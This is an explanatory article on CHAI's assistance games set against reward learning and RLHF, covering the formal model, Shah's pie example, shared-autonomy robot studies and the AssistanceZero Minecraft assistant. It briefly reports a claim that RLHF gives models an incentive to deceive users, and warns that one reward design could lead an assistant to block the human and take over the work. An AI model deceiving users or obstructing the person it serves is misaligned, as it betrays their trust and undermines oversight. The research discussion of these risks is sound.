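# Assistance games compared with reward learning and RLHF: technical work from the Center for Human-Compatible AI

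## How do reward learning, RLHF and assistance games differ?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. Both act in the same environment for a reward that depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed the model since 2016 as a way to design AI assistants. The more common approach is to estimate what people want and then train a system to pursue the estimate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions, grew out of that approach.

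Two CHAI papers make the case for assistance games. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs for optimal agents. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, they claim that a system that learns about people's wishes while acting can make plans that are impossible when learning and acting are separate. They left open how to build such an agent. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, although it can't see the house plan. They also argue that RLHF gives a model an incentive to deceive its users, that assistance games remove this incentive, and that the method could one day replace RLHF in training language models.

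### Reward learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The reward function scores outcomes or actions, and the agent learns a policy, which maps what it has observed to its next action. Writing a reward function by hand is risky. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

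Reward learning replaces the handwritten rule with an estimate. Shah describes it as two modules. One estimates the reward function by asking people questions or watching them work, and its estimate may be a probability distribution over many candidates. The other acts to maximize expected reward under that estimate. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call this separating the "What?" from the "How?" and count it as an advantage. Engineers who understand the learned reward function know what the agent is optimizing for, and they can substitute a more capable agent later.

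The learning and acting modules can run at the same time, as they do in the setup of Leike and colleagues. The split only prevents the acting module from basing its choice of plan on the expectation that the learning module will learn more later.

### RLHF, step by step

The method has its roots in simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behavior they preferred. They fitted a reward function r to the answers by assuming that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

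P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The agent trained on the predicted reward while new comparisons kept coming in.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adapted this to language at OpenAI. Their system, InstructGPT, set the pattern that later accounts treat as standard:

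1. Pretraining. A model (here GPT-3) learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. That makes it fluent, but not reliable at following instructions.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this step.
3. Human comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and labelers rank them, this time for 33,000 prompts.
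4. Reward model. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answer a labeler would prefer, and gives every answer a score.
5. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the model toward answers that score higher.

RLHF worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

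The last step of RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the objective as expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities π have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without some such restraint, the model can over-optimize the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people like.

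Lambert also points out that RLHF uses little of ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the episode ends. In the standard setup, the answer doesn't affect what the user writes next. Researchers can model longer conversations, but they usually use a horizon of one step.

Current practice differs from the five-step version. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a production system seldom goes through the pipeline only once; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that some methods, notably Direct Preference Optimization, skip the explicit reward model. Lambert adds that leading models now go through many rounds of training, some of which use rewards for answers that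 a program can check.

RLHF's training process is a form of reward learning, because one model estimates the reward and another learns to maximize it. The finished chatbot is harder to classify, because it is a single policy that no longer consults the reward model. Shah distinguishes how people train a system from what the trained system does, and says the 2020 paper's argument is about what the trained system does. On this view, human feedback could produce a system that behaves like an assistance-game agent or one that behaves like a reward learner, so a proof about ideal reward learners does not automatically apply to a model trained with RLHF. Christiano and colleagues also remarked in 2017 that their own method could count as a special case of CHAI's assistance game, in which the human can only state preferences.

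### The assistance game

The idea predates CHAI's version. Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) studied hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of planning and consists of states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and rewards. Fern's group hid the goal from the assistant and treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions to teach the machine. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior, assuming the person is simply doing the task well.

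Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper and *AssistanceZero*, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Russell thinks assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. The 2016 paper ended with a similar idea, that it is best "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all."

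Formally, in the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, an assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states s;
- one set of actions aᴴ for the human and another, aᴿ, for the assistant (R for robot);
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, the hidden information that fixes what counts as good;
- a prior p(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and θ;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for the next state;
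- a shared reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the Minecraft game, θ is the plan of the house. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

At the start of the game, s and θ are drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior and see the state, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players choose an action and receive the same reward, and the state changes. (In some versions, the human moves first.) Each sees the other's actions. The assistant's policy πᴿ therefore depends on the history of states and actions, and the human's policy πᴴ depends on the state and θ. The assistant's history excludes rewards because they would reveal information about θ.

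A pair of policies has one joint score, the expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The sum runs over the steps of the game, and the expectation averages over the draw of s and θ and every random choice after it. J includes no separate reward for learning θ. The assistant gains from learning only where better knowledge leads to more reward later, which links learning to acting.

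### From two players to one

If the human's policy is fixed, with a known probability for every action given the state and θ, the human becomes part of the environment rather than a player who makes choices. The human's reactions still depend on θ, which the assistant cannot see.

To write this as a one-player problem, take the pair (s, θ) as the full state. The assistant sees s. It never sees θ, which stays constant throughout. The probability of the next state is an average over what the human might do:

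P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

with the sum running over the human's actions. Averaging the reward in the same way leaves one decision-maker, a partly hidden state, known dynamics and a reward. That is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the equivalence to the 2020 paper and call the result an assistance POMDP.

The assistant treats the human's actions as evidence about θ. If b(θ) is its current belief in each θ, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as proportional to b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a small example with building blocks and two possible target shapes, A and B. At one point, a person who wants A has to put the next block at the side, while a person who wants B can just as well put it at the side or on top. If the assistant starts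 with a belief of 1/4 in A and sees the block go to the side, the weights are 1/4 × 1 for A and 3/4 × 1/2 for B, so its belief in A rises to 0.4.

With two shapes, this is simple arithmetic. In general, an exact solution has to keep a probability for every possible θ and update all of them after each observation. The Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Planning is also hard, because the value of an action depends on what the assistant may find out afterwards, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 combinations per step and 10⁴⁰ sequences of play in twenty steps. *AssistanceZero* therefore searches for a good approximate solution.

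### Best response and best pair

An assistant policy is a best response to a particular human policy if it achieves the highest J when paired with that policy. This is a weaker condition than being part of the optimal joint policy, the pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) with the highest J of all pairs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a human and a robot making paperclips and staples. The human makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, the human makes two staples. The robot's best response to people who act that way is to make 90 staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or 46.9. If the human had instead made one of each, the robot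 would have inferred that θ is close to a half and made 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each reduces the value of the human's own items by 0.02 but increases the total by about 4.

In the best arrangement, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot interprets that choice accordingly. Averaged over all values of θ, this adds only about 0.3 to a total of 69. The failure is worse in the blocks example. With a belief of 0.4 in A, the robot still considers B likelier and goes on to build it. Placing a block on top would also have pointed to B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever the robot's starting belief in A is below 1/3, a person who wants A has no move that stops the robot from building B. The robot's response is optimal for a person who ignores it, but a real person would try to communicate with it.

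Finding the best pair of policies is a different computation from solving the assistance POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to another POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator gives both players their instructions before the human learns θ. Solving that POMDP is exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, but it is still hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler game in which the human makes one move each round and the assistant responds. Even this game has 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, about 30 billion, if there are ten possible preferences and each player has five actions. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms come close to at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair would have received. The paper also proves that no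 efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP.

A more basic difficulty, which the 2016 paper acknowledges, is that nobody can program the human player. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP that equilibria in these games need to be thought about carefully. A person and a machine that share a code can communicate any amount of information about θ, but if their codes differ slightly, the machine may do arbitrarily badly.

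Laidlaw and colleagues therefore look for a best response to a fixed human model, which they built partly from recordings of real players. Their definition lets the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in that paper's result, the optimal pair of policies also depends on the robot's belief, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise give the human a policy that takes the belief into account. The difference matters for teaching, because someone who explains a house in stages will act differently in the same state depending on what the assistant has already understood. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a version of this in their own data, where a human model with memory predicted the players' actions better than one without.

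## What can an assistance agent do that a two-phase learner cannot?

Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant has a single planning problem, and its plan can include finding out what the person wants. On TalkRL, Shah described three advantages this gives the agent.

### Baking a pie for someone who is out

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it.

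Some invented numbers show what this plan is worth. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking costs 0.1, because it bothers Alice. If the robot starts baking only after Alice gets home, the pie is late, which costs 0.3. The expected rewards are then:

- guess a filling and bake the pie: 1/3, or about 0.33;
- wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie: 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6;
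- make the crust, wait, ask, then add the filling: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

A two-phase learner has to finish learning before it starts acting, so it can't follow the last plan. It can get 0.6 at best, and the gap of 0.3 is due entirely to the late start. If Alice didn't mind a late pie, or if she answered her phone at work, the two-phase learner would do just as well as the assistance agent. The argument therefore applies to tasks in which useful work can begin before the important information arrives.

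The acting module in a reward learner misses the good plan because it treats the estimate it receives as final. It scores each plan by its average reward, giving each filling a probability of 1/3. Making a crust can then never score more than 1/3, because nothing in the plan will change those probabilities. If there is also a frozen pie that Alice would value at 0.4, the acting module serves it. An assistance agent starts on the crust, because its calculation includes Alice's future answer.

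### Why two-phase assistance is reward learning

The 2020 paper also proved that assistance and reward learning become the same problem if the assistance game has two separate phases. In the first phase, the human and the robot only communicate. In the second, the robot acts and learns nothing more about θ. Let b(θ) be the robot's belief when the first phase ends. Nothing later can change b, so the robot's best policy π is the one that maximizes

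Σ b(θ) · J(π; θ),

where J(π; θ) is the expected return of π if θ is the true reward parameter. That is precisely what the acting module of a reward learner does, and the communication phase is the work of the learning module.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a related result for apprenticeship learning, in which a person first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. The robot's best policy when working alone is to act on the average value of θ under its belief. In their paperclip game, a robot that knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3 should act as if θ were 1/6. It should make 90 staples, with an expected value of 75, instead of 50 paperclips and 50 staples, which are worth 50 in total.

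Reward learning is thus an assistance game with some of the robot's options removed. Removing options can't improve the best available result, so an optimal assistance agent will get at least as much reward on average as an optimal two-phase learner, as long as both start from the same correct prior and the same correct model of the human. It will get more only if one of the removed options is useful.

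### Asking only what matters

Shah's next example is a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function. It asks what time the owner likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what color the owner would paint the house, and where the owner would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All these questions are relevant to θ. A person wouldn't ask the last one because the situation will probably never come up, but judging that requires predicting what the robot will be doing, and those predictions belong to the acting module.

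The value of a question is the expected reward of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best plan without it. In the original pie problem, before the frozen pie is added, the question about fillings is worth 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, far more than the 0.1 reward lost by asking it. The question about Martians is worth almost nothing, because the answer wouldn't change any plan the robot is likely to carry out. A learning module designed only to remove as much uncertainty as possible would rank the Martian question higher. If there are eight equally likely hiding places, its answer carries 3 bits of information, compared with about 1.6 for a choice among three fillings.

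Active reward learning lets the robot choose its questions but doesn't by itself give it a way to judge which answers will be useful. The equivalence result makes this objection less serious than Shah's example suggests. If reward learning is the same problem as two-phase assistance, an *optimal* reward learner also chooses questions for their effect on later reward, so it would leave out the Martians.

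An assistance agent can postpone a question until it knows whether the answer matters, which a two-phase learner cannot do. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that the question will become relevant. Asking at the start incurs the full penalty every time, while asking only when the need arises reduces the average penalty to 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. A household robot might need to know about thousands of small preferences, so waiting would spare its owner many unnecessary questions.

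### Taking turns between learning and acting

An obvious fix is to alternate the two modules, for example ten steps of learning, then ten of acting. Shah and colleagues called this interactive reward learning and included it because people often suggested it to them. The robot can now correct its estimate after it has started work. If a learning turn happens to fall when the crust is ready and Alice is home, she gets the right pie.

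But the robot succeeds by luck. During each acting turn, the acting module plans as if the current estimate were final, so it may serve the frozen pie, or put apples in the crust before the next learning turn. The learning module chooses questions without information about what the robot will do next.

A two-phase learner is limited because neither module is designed to take the other into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ. An engineer could therefore build one module that updates the belief and another that uses it to choose actions, without losing any reward, as long as the second module accounts for how the belief may change later. Shah's definition of reward learning excludes such a system, although it has two modules and one of them estimates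 rewards. Someone who calls it reward learning with a better planner can still accept the 2020 paper's whole argument and disagree only about the name.

### Helping with the task at hand

The remaining advantage on Shah's list is that an assistance agent can learn from what people do, without asking them anything. For example, a kitchen robot might start with obvious jobs such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, then fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie. It can help with that pie if it already knows enough about kitchens and about what people tend to want. Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs a full demonstration first, often with the person steering the robot by remote control. Even if the robot could learn by watching instead, it would have to see a whole pie being made before it could help with the next one.

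Training can produce this kind of behavior. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an agent alongside another agent that knew the current task. The learner came to seek information, and question-answering emerged between the two. The trained agent could then learn from a human user without a reward function or a set of demonstrations, and the agent and human together did significantly better than the human alone. But the setting was simple, and Laidlaw and colleagues count it among the small grid worlds that preceded their own work.

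### Experiments with shared control

Roboticists had already tested part of the idea with people. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied robots that share a task with a person whose goal they don't know. Most earlier systems predicted one goal and helped only when confidence in that prediction was high, an approach the paper calls predict-then-act. Javdani and colleagues' system instead kept a probability for every goal, updated it from the person's movements, and chose actions that reduced the expected remaining cost across all the goals.

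The clearest results came from a feeding task. Participants used a joystick to position a robot arm's fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and excluded one from the analysis. Each participant was meant to make five attempts with each of four methods: the joystick alone, predict-then-act, the new method, and a fully automatic arm that chose the bite itself.

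Predict-then-act could not confidently identify the goal 69% of the time, and gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average. People using the new method had usually finished by then, taking 18.5 seconds on average. The new method could turn the fork downward and move it toward the plate before identifying which bite the person wanted, much as the other robot could make a crust before identifying the filling. People also switched modes less often and moved the joystick less with the new method than with predict-then-act, and they ranked it higher. They succeeded more often too, though that difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0498). The fully automatic arm was faster still, but it ignored what people wanted to eat, and one participant complained of not getting the marshmallow.

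In a simpler experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used both shared methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The new method was again faster and needed less joystick movement. But people felt less in control with it, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own." Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (the new method), which leans towards predict-then-act but is not significantly different from the neutral 4.

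In the third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50% confident of the person's goal, while the new robot kept adjusting. The new robot never came within 8 centimeters of the person's hand, which counted as a collision. The predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44% of the time. But the new robot moved more slowly, and the job took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6. People's ratings depended on whether they had seen a collision, and the method made no significant difference beyond that.

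Across the three tasks, helping before the goal was certain brought clear gains in feeding, mixed results in gift wrapping, and some loss of people's sense of control. The experiments are weaker evidence for combining learning and acting, because predict-then-act is a crude form of reward learning. An acting module that maximized average reward over all possible goals would probably also turn the fork downward early, since every bite requires it.

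### What the approximation leaves out

Javdani and colleagues wrote their problem as a POMDP but could not solve it exactly, so they used an approximation called QMDP or hindsight optimization. It calculates the best result the robot could achieve if it knew the goal, does this for each possible goal, and averages the results, weighted by the goals' current probabilities. The robot therefore plans as if it will know the goal after its next action. They point out that such a method "never explicitly gathers information."

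In the pie example, QMDP values making the crust at 1, because it assumes that the robot will then know the right filling without having to ask. The true value is 0.9, and a reward learner's acting module would value it at 1/3. So a robot using QMDP makes the crust, which is the right first step. Once Alice comes home, adding apples immediately is worth 1/3 and asking her is worth 0.9. But if waiting another minute has no penalty, QMDP values waiting at 1, because it assumes the answer will arrive by itself. The robot therefore waits, repeats the same calculation each minute, and never asks.

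This did little harm in the experiments, because people continually supplied information by moving the joystick or reaching for a box. Javdani and colleagues even saw an advantage in it, because an arm that deliberately gathered information would push the user toward positions where different goals call for different movements, and earlier research suggested that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. The experiments therefore tested learning from behavior during a task and acting under uncertainty, but couldn't test choosing questions or making plans that depend on how much an answer burdens the user and when it arrives.

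### Optimal agents and approximate ones

The 2020 paper's argument assumes optimal agents. Real agents have to approximate optimal behavior, so the guarantee that assistance is at least as good as reward learning no longer holds for them.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) compared the two approaches and found no advantage for the assistance agent. They simulated a manager who decided how much of three products to make over 50 time steps and tended to over- or underestimate demand. One assistant watched the manager for a while, inferred the reward function and the bias, then took over permanently. Another normally made the decisions itself but, when it was too uncertain, could hand control back for a step and learn from what the manager did. They used this second assistant to represent the designs of Shah and of Hadfield-Menell and their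 colleagues, with the added ability to infer biases.

Over 20 runs, the two-phase assistant scored 165.6 on average and the one that kept learning scored 163.1. This gap is small compared with the standard errors of about 9. The manager alone scored 123.7. The two-phase score was somewhat inflated because it came from the best of several switching times, but even allowing for that, continued learning brought no visible benefit.

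A third assistant, which only gave advice, scored 185.5, almost as much as the 187.6 of an automatic system that knew the true reward function. It also learned as it worked, but the manager made every decision and could reject bad suggestions. In a second simulation, about planning a day trip from 100 possible sights, De Peuter and Kaski attributed most of the adviser's lead to this ability to reject suggestions, because the adviser's estimate of the reward function was only slightly better than its rivals'. The assistants that kept learning in that simulation planned only two steps ahead, which gave them little opportunity to form the long plans that the pie example depends on.

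## How does AssistanceZero work, and how much does it help people?

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a test with far too many possible goals to list, but one that a university lab had enough computing power to run. They built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a simplified copy of Minecraft that runs about 100 times faster than the original. Only the human player, either a person or a program that imitates one, can see the house plan.

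### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of any type. The paper's total of over 20,000 actions seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which wasn't possible in the version used in the experiments. Placing and breaking blocks account for about 12,100 of the total. Only a few actions are possible at any moment, because players have a limited reach and can't break air.

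The house plans come from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that people built in Minecraft with no instructions about the design. The researchers shrank some of the larger houses to fit and used different houses for training and testing. About 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, but real houses are much more regular than random arrangements of blocks, so a few blocks of a wall can reveal a lot about the rest.

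Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the state s into the house θ. The shared reward for a step is the reduction in that number:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text gives the signs used here.)

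If the assistant believes that a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Judged on that step alone, the block is worth placing only if p is above 1/2. The assistant can be useful well before it knows the whole house, because digging a foundation requires much less knowledge of the plan than adding the final decorations.

### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

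The researchers first trained an assistant to work with a fixed human model, using PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used in the last step of training InstructGPT. PPO tries actions and makes the ones followed by high reward more likely, without simulating what will happen next. It easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan, but when the plan was hidden, the PPO assistant contributed 0.0% of the house on average over 1,000 test games.

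Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. The assistant is rewarded or penalized for the human's actions as well as its own, and even sensible guesses about blocks are sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do neither.

The researchers tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With all three changes, the assistant built 7.2% of the house, and the human model's place and break actions fell from 200 to 191. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions also changes the game in a way the paper calls potentially dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from placing blocks and then placing them itself.

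They also trained the PPO network to predict the house as a side task. Adding this task to the best version lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the goal was evidently not enough without a good way to use the prediction when choosing actions.

### Planning with a hidden goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses an action by simulating many possible sequences of actions. Each simulation requires the state and reward that follow each action. In MBAG, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see.

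AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate both. The network takes in the history h of states and actions and has four outputs:

- a policy π(aᴿ | h), which gives promising assistant actions a higher probability;
- a value, which estimates the total future reward;
- a goal prediction p(θ | h), which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
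- a prediction p(aᴴ | h) of the human's next action.

The network predicts the goal with 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰ by treating each location separately. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network outputs 50% stone and 50% wood at every location, without recording that the blocks must match. This doesn't affect the expected reward of an action, because the reward adds up block by block. Once the human places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

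The search repeats the following cycle 100 times for each decision in training and 20 times in testing:

1. Choose the assistant action a with the highest Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average return that the search has found for a, n is the number of times it has tried a at this point, N is its total number of tries at this point, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
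2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, add it and both actions to the history to get h′, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal prediction.
4. If the search has visited h′ before, continue from there with step 1. If not, run the network on h′ to get all four outputs.
5. Use the rewards along the path and the value estimate at its end to update the averages Q.

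The actions that the search tried most often then get the highest probability.

The network updates its goal prediction in step 4, after each simulated human action. Suppose the assistant considers adding a stone block to a wall. If the simulated human breaks the block, the network lowers the probability that the rest of the wall should be stone, and if the human leaves it and keeps building, the network raises that probability. The search uses the updated prediction in each simulated future to evaluate later actions. It can therefore give a high value to an action that will prompt an informative reaction, even if the action's immediate expected reward is negative.

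AssistanceZero has a separate output for predicting the goal, but it isn't reward learning as Shah defines it, because its planning allows for what it will learn later. A reward learner's acting module would use the same belief about the goal in every simulated future.

AssistanceZero uses the updated belief to calculate the human's part of the reward. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance to glass at some location, and the simulated human puts glass there. Under the earlier belief, the action would be worth 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. But the human knows the plan, so the action is strong evidence for glass. If the updated probability is 95%, the action is worth +0.9. AssistanceZero uses the earlier belief for its own part of the reward, since its own actions reveal nothing new about the plan.

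The search looks only a short way ahead. Twenty simulations add 20 nodes to the tree, and the value output has to estimate the rewards beyond them. Games can last 1,500 steps, but the discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 8% of its full value. The assistant therefore has little reason to seek information that will be useful only much later.

### Training the network

Training alternates between playing games with the search and adjusting the network to fit the results. The loss, which training tries to make small, is a weighted sum of five terms:

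- the KL divergence between the search's action probabilities and the policy output, which trains the policy to imitate the search;
- the squared error of the value estimate;
- minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the true house;
- minus the log of the probability that it gave to the human's actual next action;
- the KL divergence between the current goal prediction and the one made when the game was played.

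The last term is there because the goal prediction tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Removing this term lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25.2% to 18.1%, and removing memory lowered it to about zero.

Computing the third term requires the correct house plan, which the simulator has for every training house. At each step, training can therefore compare the network's prediction with the true block at all 1,100 locations, whereas PPO learns mainly from a single noisy reward per step. AssistanceZero also trained on more steps of play, about 8.2 million compared with 4.9 million for PPO.

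With the same human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Performance stayed the same when the researchers switched off the search after training and used the policy alone. The search helped during training by providing better actions for the policy to imitate.

### Choosing a human model

An assistant that works well with a simulated builder may not work well with a person. To collect data on real building, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games with five people. The person built alone in half of the games, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan.

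The researchers compared eight human models of three kinds. Imitation models, which learn from the recordings to predict a person's next action, predicted single actions best but built too slowly because small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes, the best of them had finished 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. Reward-based models, which learn to build by reinforcement learning without any human data, predicted human actions very poorly. After three minutes, they had finished about 80% of a house, compared with 25% for people.

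The third kind, piKL, runs a tree search that starts from the imitation model's probabilities. The result is a compromise between earning reward and acting like the people in the recordings. The researchers adjusted the balance until the model predicted actions fairly well and built at a human pace:

| Builder, working alone | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
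| piKL, all recordings | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. The median number of human actions was 241 without help, 212 and 227 with assistants trained with the reward-based models, 190 to 204 with the imitation models, and 176 to 182 with the piKL models. A poor human model could thus remove most of the benefit of a good algorithm. For the remaining experiments, they used the piKL model based on all 18 games.

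That model is an imperfect stand-in for a person because it plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never selects actions for how well they show the assistant what to build. Any teaching comes from habits that the imitation model learned from five people.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

For comparison, the researchers built an assistant the way developers begin training a chatbot. They generated 10,000 games with a model that imitates human players, removed the house plans from the data, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like autocomplete, this pretrained assistant acts only when it is confident about what the human would do next. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player from the recorded games, trying 540 combinations of training settings.

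These are the results with the piKL human model:

| Assistant | Human actions | Built by assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| SFT | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

In a test with a human model, AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions the human took by 27%, while the SFT assistant reduced it by less than 2%. But AssistanceZero had trained with the same human model, and the SFT assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate, so a test with real players gives a fairer comparison.

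### The study with real players

Sixteen people took part, each with a different house from the test set. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human player. People build a house faster when they have built it before, so the researchers balanced the order of the four conditions across participants. They didn't tell participants which assistant they were playing with, or that the assistants differed.

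Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extended 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of these averages, so AssistanceZero clearly rated above the SFT assistant and below the expert. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). With sixteen participants, this is decent evidence of a reduction but gives only a rough estimate of its size. The block count also leaves out walking around and the effort of monitoring the assistant.

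Laidlaw and colleagues describe a video from the study in which the person outlines a foundation and the assistant starts digging out the inside. In another, the assistant watches the person begin a roof and continues it while the person works elsewhere. In a third, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps remove the rest. Participants specifically praised this ability to learn from corrections, and said that the SFT assistant was no help at all.

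Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a later open-source Minecraft assistant that uses AssistanceZero's setup and retrains on recordings of its user's games. It gives no figures on how well the assistant works.

### No RLHF baseline and no questions

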